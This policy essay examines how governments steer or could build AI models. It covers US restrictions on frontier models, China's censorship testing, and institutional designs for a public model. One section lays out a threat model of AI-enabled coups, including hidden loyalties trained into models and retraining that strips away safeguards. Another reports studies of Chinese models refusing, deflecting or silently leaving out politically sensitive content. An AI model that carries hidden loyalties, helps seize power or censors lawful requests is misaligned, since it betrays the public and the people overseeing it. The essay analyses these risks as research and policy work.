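| Supply chain labels on Anthropic | The defence secretary | Two procurement laws | Yes, and it won one case and lost the other |
| Pre-release access | The president, with the NSA director choosing the models | Executive order | No enforceable rights, but it can decline to take part |
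| Restriction on Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Only with difficulty |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | White House offices | None made public | No formal decision to appeal |
| Testing framework | The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA | The June order | Unknown |
| September accord | The companies and the task force | Voluntary agreement | Nothing to appeal, since it can withdraw |

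The least formal interventions were the hardest to challenge. Anthropic got two full court rulings on the labels because Hegseth had to cite a statute and sign a document. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no such document to challenge.

### How China steers its companies

China's government has steered technology companies for much longer and has more ways to do it. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, which also covers political content. Large private companies have Communist Party committees, through which officials can say what they want without a written order. The Cairo Review also lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, government purchasing and partnerships with state-owned companies.

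State investors often need only a small stake to influence a company. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, a stake that would give an ordinary shareholder almost no influence, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

The Chinese state also influences who gets computing power. State-owned companies build large computing centres, and the current five-year plan covers leasing computing capacity, evaluating models and monitoring computing nationally. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, and some provinces offered cheaper electricity to data centres that used Chinese chips. These measures pushed companies towards domestic suppliers, even though their chips were generally worse for training.

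With this much influence, the government has little need to own the leading developers, and The Cairo Review argues that it also has a strong reason not to. Developers depend on elite engineers, open research, quick product cycles and paying customers. If the state took one over, its best researchers might leave and the rest might have to wait for officials to approve their work. The developer could then fall behind its rivals even with privileged access to computers.

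This is one analyst's reading of Chinese policy documents, which stress attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms. But it fits later events, as private Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the frontier. The US government has a similar reason to be careful, because most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board fired Altman in 2023.

A war over Taiwan, a serious accident or a developer that refused official guidance might change Beijing's mind about leaving AI companies in private hands. Even then, The Cairo Review expects officials to start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions. These measures could make a private company serve the state without changing its owner.

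The Chinese and American systems have different weaknesses. Chinese companies have little hope of defeating the Party in court, though they know they must register their chatbots. In the United States the courts are independent, but in the summer of 2026 companies often didn't know what the rules were.

### Does steering serve the public?

As a way of controlling AI, steering has two big advantages over building a public model. It is cheaper, because the government pays for some officials and testers instead of a frontier programme at $23–28 billion a year. It also reaches the models that matter most. The Commerce Department stopped Mythos 5 in an evening. Switzerland can decide everything about Apertus until its release, but that doesn't affect what Mythos 5 can do.

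But speed and reach only help the public if officials use them well, and the public has no good way to find out whether they did. Without knowing the reasons for the Fable 5 letter, voters can't tell whether it prevented serious cyberattacks or cut off a useful product for 19 days over a trivial flaw, so they can't reward or punish the officials responsible.

Approving customers one at a time also gives officials an easy way to favor their friends. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's offer of shares led to easier approval. Anthropic's experience is more worrying, because Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The appeals court disagreed about the motive, attributing the label it reviewed to the contract dispute. Still, companies that hope to sell to the government now have a good reason to avoid criticizing it.

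Steering private models can also weaken a government's influence abroad. Lockwood doubted that a big technology firm would ever cut off the US government, but in June the US government cut off everyone else's access to Fable 5, and any foreign hospital or ministry that relied on the model lost it without warning. The Cairo Review expects such episodes to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because Washington cannot withdraw them. If that happens, American officials will have more control over American models but less influence over which models the rest of the world uses.

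### What a statute, publication and court review would change

Congress could set out the government's powers in a statute, which would need to specify which models officials can restrict, who decides, what evidence they need and how long a restriction can last. Anthropic says it would accept a power to block unsafe releases if the process were transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A statute would also outlast a change of president, unlike Biden's reporting rules, which Trump ended without needing Congress.

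A vague law could make arbitrary decisions easier to defend. Hegseth's second label survived because the appeals court read the 2018 law broadly. Congress could fix that problem by stating that openly refusing a contract term doesn't make a company a security risk.

The easiest reform would be for the government to publish the testing framework, the thresholds and a short explanation of each restriction, while keeping the test questions and the details of any jailbreak secret. With that information, independent researchers could have checked Anthropic's claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Officials may reasonably worry that even a short explanation would help attackers, but they could delay it until the developer had fixed the problem. In this case, that would have meant waiting less than three weeks.

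Court review must be fast to be useful. The appeals court agreed to speed up Anthropic's case but still took 200 days to decide it. Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, so a developer that won after 200 days might get back a model that freely available models had already matched. Lin's court was more helpful because it temporarily blocked the government's bans within three weeks of the lawsuit.

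Congress could let officials suspend a model for 14 days, then require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Judges with access to classified evidence already review secret surveillance requests, though they usually hear only from the government. When reviewing a model's suspension, they should also hear from the developer's lawyers.

Even a fast court can help only if someone sues. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may prefer a private deal, as Anthropic did in June, and its users would struggle to sue. Congress should therefore require agencies to report and explain every restriction to it, whether or not the company objects. A one-week deadline would have required the Commerce Department to explain the Fable 5 letter by 19 June, while the model was still offline.

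## Who would decide how a public model behaves?

When a government steers a private model, the company still writes most of the principles the model follows. A government with its own model would have to write them itself or choose someone else to do it. In a democracy, that authority comes from voters and reaches the model through a chain of delegation, in which each group hands a task to the next and tries to check the result.

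### From the ballot to the model

| Handover | What gets passed on | How the public's wishes can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to legislature | A vote for a party's whole programme | Few people choose a party for its AI policy |
| Legislature to ministry | A statute with words such as "impartial" | The ministry decides what the words mean |
| Ministry to agency | A budget, targets and informal requests | Officials try to please the minister rather than follow the statute |
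| Agency to engineers | Written principles | Engineers choose the examples and scores that turn principles into training |
| Engineers to model | Training | The model learns something other than what the engineers intended |

Elections are slow compared with AI development. Apertus released a new version after ten months, and a government that kept up that pace would release four or five models in a four-year term. Kahn (2026) supports public options in *The Public Options Tool Kit* but warns that a corrupt administration can enrich itself between elections. Kahn therefore wants checks that keep working when the administration changes.

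A public model can also depart from the public's wishes when everyone involved is honest. A law that requires "impartial" answers doesn't specify how much space a model should give to a fringe medical theory, so someone in the ministry has to decide. Engineers then make further choices that voters don't hear about. For example, the Apertus team used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to score answers against the Swiss charter, and those scores influenced what counted as Swiss neutrality.

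### Models don't always follow their principles

Even democratically chosen principles might not produce the behaviour they describe, because developers can't yet reliably make a model follow a written document. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested the company's models on 596 prompts covering every section of the Model Spec that deals with text. GPT-4o, from 2024, complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The prompts were everyday requests with no attempt to trick the models, and an OpenAI model graded the responses.

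Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used a harder test. They wrote four questions for each rule, starting with a direct request and ending with one that pressed the model to break the rule. GPT-4o failed 70.7 per cent of the rules that the Model Spec words as absolute. One Claude model failed none of the absolute rules in Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's Constitution, and another failed 9.1 per cent. The judge was also a Claude model. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in the same order, but the choice of judge changed one model's overall score by as much as 22 points out of 100.

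*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, also found that Anthropic's models followed their principles best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 per cent. Anthropic reports that its newer Opus 5 scores particularly high. Models are evidently getting better at following principles, but a minister still couldn't promise parliament that a public model would obey a particular rule.

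Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, points out that a developer could respond to public consultation by changing the document but not the model. The public would notice only if it received regular test results and reports of serious violations. Someone with access to the model's hidden instructions can also bypass every earlier step. Chan attributes the frequent antisemitic comments that xAI's Grok made in July 2025 to an unauthorised change to such instructions. One possible safeguard is hardware that lets outsiders check whether the instructions in use match the published ones.

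### Four kinds of institution

| | Ministry department | Contractor-run national laboratory | Chartered corporation (the BBC) | Independent commission (the US Federal Reserve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | The head of government picks the minister, who approves senior officials | The contractor picks the director, with the government's approval | Ministers pick the chair and four other members of a board of 14, and the board picks the director-general | The president, with the Senate's consent |
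| Who funds it? | The legislature, every year | The legislature, through the contract | Households, through a fee that ministers set | It lives off its own earnings |
| Who can remove them? | The head of government, at any time | The contractor can remove the director, and the government can replace the contractor | The board can dismiss the director-general | The president, but only for cause |
| Who can give orders? | The minister | The government, within the contract | Nobody, except that ministers can ban specified material | Nobody, on interest rates |

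**A ministry department** has the shortest chain of command, so voters know whom to blame. The minister can also change what the department publishes. Argentina's national statistics institute was part of the economy ministry when the government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index in 2007. For years afterwards the institute reported inflation of around 10 per cent, while independent estimates were often above 20. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its figures. With a price index, as with a public model, most people see only the output and can't easily check how officials produced it.

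**A contractor-run laboratory** gives scientists some protection from the minister because the contractor employs them, and the law can strengthen that protection. Every year the directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories assess whether the weapons still work. The secretaries of energy and defence can add comments, but by law they must send the directors' reports to the president unchanged. The head of testing for a public model could have a similar right to send results to the legislature. But the government would still choose and pay for the laboratory's work, and a contractor that hopes to keep its contract has a reason to please the government.

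**A chartered corporation** has a public mission and its own board. The BBC's charter requires it to provide impartial news, and ministers don't edit its programmes. But they have a narrow power to forbid material, and in 1988 they used it to ban broadcasts of the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin, the Irish Republican Army and several other groups. The ban lasted until 1994, but the BBC got round it by having actors read the words. Such a ban might be harder to get round on an AI service, since a model that has learned to avoid a subject may avoid it everywhere.

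Ministers also have slower ways to put pressure on the BBC. The UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025) reports that the BBC's licence-fee income has fallen by more than 30 per cent in real terms in a decade. The charter expires at the end of 2027, and the government drafts the next one for Parliament to debate, according to the UK government's *Review of the BBC Royal Charter*. The UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) reports that MPs warned in October 2026 that the BBC faced managed decline without change.

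The UK government is considering its role in appointing the BBC's board. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson* argues that ministers should give up that role and that an independent body should set the licence fee. The Media Reform Coalition similarly argues in *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) that a permanent charter would achieve little if ministers kept their powers over appointments and money. That seems right, and it would apply equally to an AI corporation.

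**An independent commission** can make unpopular decisions and survive them. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate to about 20 per cent in 1981 to stop inflation. Unemployment later rose above 10 per cent and builders sent the bank pieces of wood in protest, but neither President Carter nor President Reagan overruled it. Inflation fell from more than 14 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1983.

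A central bank is easier to trust with this much freedom because everyone can see whether prices are stable. People don't agree on what a well-behaved model would say about immigration, so experts who decide that would be settling a political question. A commission is better suited to testing whether a model follows principles that someone else has chosen.

Protection from dismissal also has limits. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although it suggested that the Federal Reserve was different. Politicians can disable a commission by leaving its seats empty. The US Sentencing Commission, which advises judges on prison terms, had too few members to change its guidelines between early 2019 and August 2022.

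A ministry department is good enough for a model that translates tax letters, because such a model offers little to manipulate. For a general assistant, a chartered corporation with a protected income is probably the best of the four. It could have a laboratory train the model and a separate commission test it, so a minister who wanted to change an answer secretly would need all three institutions to cooperate.

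### Asking the public about values

Public consultation can bring people's wishes to the engineers without going through ministers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 American adults. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the method:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. All of them had some familiarity with generative AI.
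2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that they thought a constitution couldn't put into effect, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, it multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
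5. The researchers kept the statements with the highest scores and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication in step 4 was meant to prevent this. Suppose one group contains two thirds of participants, and a statement is supported by 95 per cent of that group but only 30 per cent of the other. About 73 per cent of all participants support it, yet it scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, far below the cutoff of about 0.72. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. A large minority can therefore keep a principle out, although it can't get its own principle in, and people who are too few to form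 a group don't have even that protection.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and was equally good at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

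The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflicted, and many of the hardest decisions involve such conflicts.

Two years later OpenAI asked around 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank sets of four possible answers to sensitive questions. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

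OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had a reasonable argument for making the final decisions, which was that people judging single answers don't have to consider whether a permissive rule could allow manipulation on a huge scale. But OpenAI never showed the participants the final proposals, so it couldn't be sure it had understood their views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of feedback.

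A newer idea is for AI agents to speak for people who lack the time to take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide a budget between AI safety priorities using three methods. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants gave an average of 7.6 to personally joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent represent them, and 6.1 to telling a single AI system what they wanted and letting it decide.

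In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents built on Claude had more influence than agents built on four other companies' models, and those built on Mistral's had the least. A public body that used such agents would therefore have to give everyone the same model, or some people could have less influence because of which company's agent they had. However, the experiment was about budgets, and nobody has shown that agents can represent people's values well enough to train a model on the result.

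All three experiments were advisory. A law could require the public developer either to adopt a panel's principles or to explain publicly, perhaps within a month, why it had not. It should also require tests of the trained model, for the reason Chan gives.

### Neutrality rules for models that agencies buy

The US government has begun to set rules for the values of AI models, mainly those it buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires language models to be truthful when people ask for facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

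New contracts must include these requirements, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix a violation. Agencies must ask for the supplier's usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued a letter on the rules for its own purchases.

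The rules cover executive departments and wholly owned government corporations, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, but exempt national security systems. They are looser for public models than for private ones, because an agency that builds its own model only has to consider whether to apply them. If it applies them, the agency both writes and judges the documents. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

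The principles are sensible, but the administration in power interprets them, and the order's title, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", names only one kind of bias. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, add that it is unclear how biased a model has to be before an agency must reject it. They cite Washington Post tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models to give neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers in the vast majority of cases.

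Frazier and Reddie want to compare models with the public instead. For each area of government work, experts would write secret test cases and set out the facts and arguments. A panel of citizens drawn by lot would decide the cases and give reasons. Officials would then favour the models whose decisions and reasoning came closest to the panel's. A model that reached the panel's decision for reasons the panel rejected would lose marks.

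This would give the public a say over models that no government built, and it is much cheaper than building one. But Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that it rewards a model for sharing the public's mistakes, and that developers would train their models to please the panels. In technical fields such as bank regulation, panels might follow the most persuasive expert. The results would be advisory, and officials could choose another model if they had good reason.

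The lottery would be hard to rig because each round would use a new random sample. The appointed commission in charge would be more vulnerable, so Frazier and Reddie would copy the Sentencing Commission's staggered six-year terms and its limit on how many members can come from one party. Those rules did not fill the Sentencing Commission's empty seats. Frazier and Reddie would also house the new commission in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but after the Fable 5 letter, it would look more independent elsewhere.

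### A question about abortion law

Suppose a woman in Texas tells an American public model that she is ten weeks pregnant. She asks whether she can legally have an abortion and whether it would be wrong. A complete answer would say that Texas bans nearly all abortions, with an exception for medical emergencies, and that other states, such as New Mexico, allow them. It would then present the main moral arguments on each side.

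If the health department runs the model, the decision might go like this:

1. Congress requires "accurate and impartial" health information.
2. Officials interpret this to mean the complete answer, and engineers train the model to give it.
3. A new president appoints a health secretary who opposes abortion and tells officials to leave out the law in other states.
4. Officials comply, because the statute doesn't mention other states.
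5. An engineer adds one sentence to the hidden instructions, and the answer changes the same day.

Something similar has already happened to the health department's website on reproductive rights, which explained access to abortion and went offline within hours of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The courts might not prevent this either. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop family planning clinics from discussing abortion as part of a programme it funded. A secretary who supported abortion rights could use the same power to remove the moral arguments against abortion.

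Defenders of ministerial control could reply that the answer should change because voters chose the new president. That is a fair argument about how much attention the model gives to each moral view, but a poor one for leaving out the law, because the woman wouldn't know that anything was missing.

Now suppose that Congress has given the model to a chartered corporation:

1. The charter requires impartiality and forbids officials to direct the model's answers.
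2. The board adopts the complete answer after consulting a citizens' panel.
3. The new health secretary asks for the same change. The board refuses and publishes the request.
4. The secretary's allies in Congress threaten the corporation's budget.

Even if the secretary couldn't make an AI corporation change its model's answer, Congress might still do so through the corporation's budget. The law that created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting barred federal officials from controlling its programmes. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding, and the corporation shut down. An AI corporation would be safer with an income that Congress didn't vote on every year or two, though Congress could always repeal the law that provided it.

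The citizens' panel could help with the moral part of the answer, but not by voting on whether abortion is wrong. Frazier and Reddie use abortion as an example of an issue on which the public has at least two considered views, and an average of them would satisfy almost nobody. They would instead test whether a model can present each side fairly. Lawyers should determine what Texas law says, and a panel shouldn't be able to change it.

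The model may still give wrong answers, whichever institution is in charge. In OpenAI's own tests, models followed their instructions at most 89 per cent of the time. At that rate, if 100,000 people asked about abortion law, 11,000 would get an answer that broke the rules. The developer would have to check answers on such subjects against each state's current law, and keep checking as legislatures changed it.

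## Could state control itself become the danger?

A government can mislead people by changing a public model's answers, and unlike an AI company, it also commands an army and a police force. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. If AI systems had been doing the soldiers' work, Yoon might not have needed the commander's cooperation.

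### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) turn this worry into a detailed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought:

1. Seizing power illegally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can stop it by refusing.
2. AI systems may come to match or beat human experts at the work involved, such as planning, cyberattacks, weapons design and running government agencies.
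3. Leaders could then replace the people who might have refused.
4. If only a few people controlled those systems, they could seize power with little help from anyone else.

A few people could get that control openly, if a country's military AI obeyed the president even when the president broke the law. They could also get it secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into a model that appears to serve everyone. AI systems that help build their successors might pass the loyalty on. The loyalty wouldn't have to reach the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Or they could have sole use of the most capable models, and plan with help that nobody else could match.

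The argument therefore holds only if the models are good enough, they have a way to use force or run the state, a few people control them, and nobody can notice and respond in time. As of December 2026, only some of these conditions are met. Models can carry out complete cyberattacks, but armies and police forces still consist mostly of people.

East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. A government today could have a model read its citizens' messages. It wouldn't need a frontier model, and could use open weights it had downloaded. Reading 10,000 tokens of messages a day from every American would take about 3.4 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of what Fireworks, a single private host, already processes. At an assumed 30 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $375 million a year. The government would still have to get hold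 of the messages and find people willing to make the arrests.

A government can abuse a model without owning it, but state ownership removes a supplier that can refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two of the uses that matter most here. The company refused and went to court, whereas the head of a state laboratory could probably only have resigned.

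### How China tests what models say

There is much firmer evidence that governments bend models to political ends than that they could use them in a coup. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A national standard, in force since November 2025, describes how to test for this. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the test of refusals works as follows:

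1. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering 17 risks. These include inciting subversion and undermining national unity, alongside pornography and several kinds of discrimination.
2. It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".
3. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set.
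4. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second.

To pass, a model has to discuss China's political system, and a separate test checks that its answers stay within the rules. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard. But the registration system behind the standard covered 611 AI services and 306 apps by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

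### What the models refuse and leave out

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, mostly 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models less than 3 per cent. Some answers were worse than a refusal, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

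The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, since that model came out of academic research and may have differed for other reasons. But the regulator itself reported in 2025 that, during one of its campaigns, companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

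Counting refusals misses answers that change the subject. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with questions about 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had censored articles. The model returned an error or a blank for only 12. For another 72, about 11 per cent, its answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although its reasoning had used them. This never happened with 20 neutral topics such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage. Keywords are a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a protest without using the word. But a user who saw only the answer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

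The newest and best-controlled test comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. When asked to help with the same petition, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 offered a practical plan for a Canadian city but sent users in Chinese cities to official channels.

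| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of a government, but only 42 per cent of requests to criticise one without organising anybody. Collective action evidently prompted refusals more often than dissent did. This matters for the argument about coups because citizens have to organise to resist a seizure of power.

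These figures come from requests in English. In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. This is partly because the models deflected requests instead of refusing them in 23 per cent of their Chinese answers, but only 2 per cent of their English ones.

The US government's tests had similar results. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings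 and Risks* presents the censorship as a possible threat to US national security, but the academic studies make CAISI's results easier to believe.

Russia is another case besides China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, on questions in Russian about political figures, though some refusals happened only because a model didn't recognise the person.

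A foreign government can still influence American-owned models, as the table's last column suggests. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Training data is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that text from state-controlled media makes models' answers more favourable to the institutions it promotes.

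China gets these results mostly from private companies, so they are evidence about state control, not public ownership. A democracy with a public model wouldn't have to do anything similar. But the test would work with any list of forbidden subjects, and a government that owned the model could apply the test itself, without needing companies to do it.

### Favours and political pressure

A democratic government might do damage without meaning to censor anyone. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that officials with a stake in AI companies would end up deciding which firms and technical methods deserve support, and that companies would then focus on pleasing those officials. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the late 1970s ran the US agency that set airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the agency had become so protective of existing airlines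 that abolishing it would be best for passengers.

Two recent American cases support the argument, though not equally well. The Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That was political interference in a business decision, but the share was meant to allow it. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran. This is closer to what people fear with AI, because the aim was to change what the public heard, but the government owned no part of those broadcasters. The episode shows the danger of letting officials decide case by case who may operate, and a government can get that power over AI without owning any part of the companies that build it.

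The R Street Institute prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company. These leave officials much less room to favour particular companies, but they wouldn't give Ticino's migration office a translation model that keeps its documents private.

### One project or several?

The number of organisations with advanced models affects how easily anyone could abuse those models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing ones. The last column of the table is based on similar reasoning about a public model that competes with private ones.

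| | One state project | Several private companies under law | A public model among private competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Easiest, because no outsider has a comparable model | Harder, unless a company and the government work together | About as hard, unless the state keeps the best model for itself |
| Theft of weights | Fewer systems to guard, but a bigger prize | More systems to guard, though the state can help or set standards | One more system, which hardly matters if its weights are public anyway |
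| Racing between firms | Mostly ends, though teams inside the project may compete | Continues, but law can restrain it | Continues, and a public laboratory at the frontier might join in |
| Racing between states | Could go either way | Continues | Changes little, unless the government treats its model as a national champion |

A single project concentrates power in several ways. It has no rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so a hidden loyalty in its models would be harder to find. It also has less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else with weaker ones. A president with limited time can also work much more closely with one laboratory than with five. A government could promise to sell access and respect checks and balances, then later break those promises, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers to competitors.

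Competition has drawbacks too, since companies may neglect safety to stay ahead. Forethought thinks that regulation could limit this, and that companies also compete to look responsible and have reason to examine one another's systems.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might increase the US lead, and a country that is far ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. But Chinese models are so close behind that the lead would have to grow a good deal to leave much time for caution. China might also respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model weights or blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically difficult to pause.

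Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. One reason this could be wrong is that only a centralised project might be able to protect its weights. A deeper disagreement is over whether concentrated power is a greater danger than AI that its developers can't control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from such AI at under 10 per cent. People who think the chance is much higher have good reason to want fewer projects, since each one is another chance to build such a system.

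One intermediate design would limit the state to pretraining and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would keep most of the competition. However, the state would still have the newest model first, and a few months' lead might be enough for a coup.

### Are companies any safer?

Supporters of public AI can reply that private control carries many of the same risks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power. A chief executive could order engineers to train a model with a hidden loyalty, and voters couldn't remove that executive at the next election. Citizens also have constitutional rights that they can use against a government but mostly not against a company.

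This is a good argument against leaving companies alone, but it doesn't make a state monopoly safe. A government can use its police and courts to stop a company's head from carrying out a coup, but if the president is the one plotting, the police and prosecutors work for the plotter. So as long as governments remain stronger than companies, a state monopoly on the best models is more dangerous than leaving those models to companies. The worst case may be a president and a company working together, which doesn't require a public model.

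The other reply is that a public model doesn't have to be a monopoly. Apertus gives the Swiss government no power over its citizens that it couldn't get by downloading a better model. A public assistant a year behind the frontier would give a government little more power, although the government would have to be kept from reading people's conversations with it. The objection is strongest against a state laboratory that has the world's best model, shares it with nobody and supplies the army.

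### Which safeguards would survive?

Most safeguards work well against a careless official, but it is harder to stop a president who wants to use a public model against opponents and is willing to fire people and break the law.

Legal limits make clear what counts as abuse, but courts enforce them slowly. In June 2025 President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard members and 700 marines to Los Angeles. When a judge ruled in September that the government had broken an 1878 law against using the military as police, only about 300 of the troops were still there. Soldiers can at least refuse an order that breaks the law, but an AI system will do so only if its developers have trained it to.

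Published model principles could include such a rule, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want models that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. A model other developers derived from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". It is good that retraining can remove political restrictions, but it could remove a rule against helping with a coup in much the same way. Outsiders could test the public version and never see the retrained copy.

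Outside auditors might find that copy if they could get into the building and keep their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, in one night and without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. Auditors who work for the legislature are harder for a president to dismiss. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early.

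Whistleblowers have a similar problem. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of several bodies out of office, including the board that hears American civil servants' complaints of retaliation. For about half a year, that board had too few members to decide cases. AI also weakens whistleblowing as a safeguard in a way no law can fix, because a plot that needs fewer people has fewer people who could report it. A public laboratory could require several employees from different teams to approve any retraining, and let all of them take concerns directly to the legislature.

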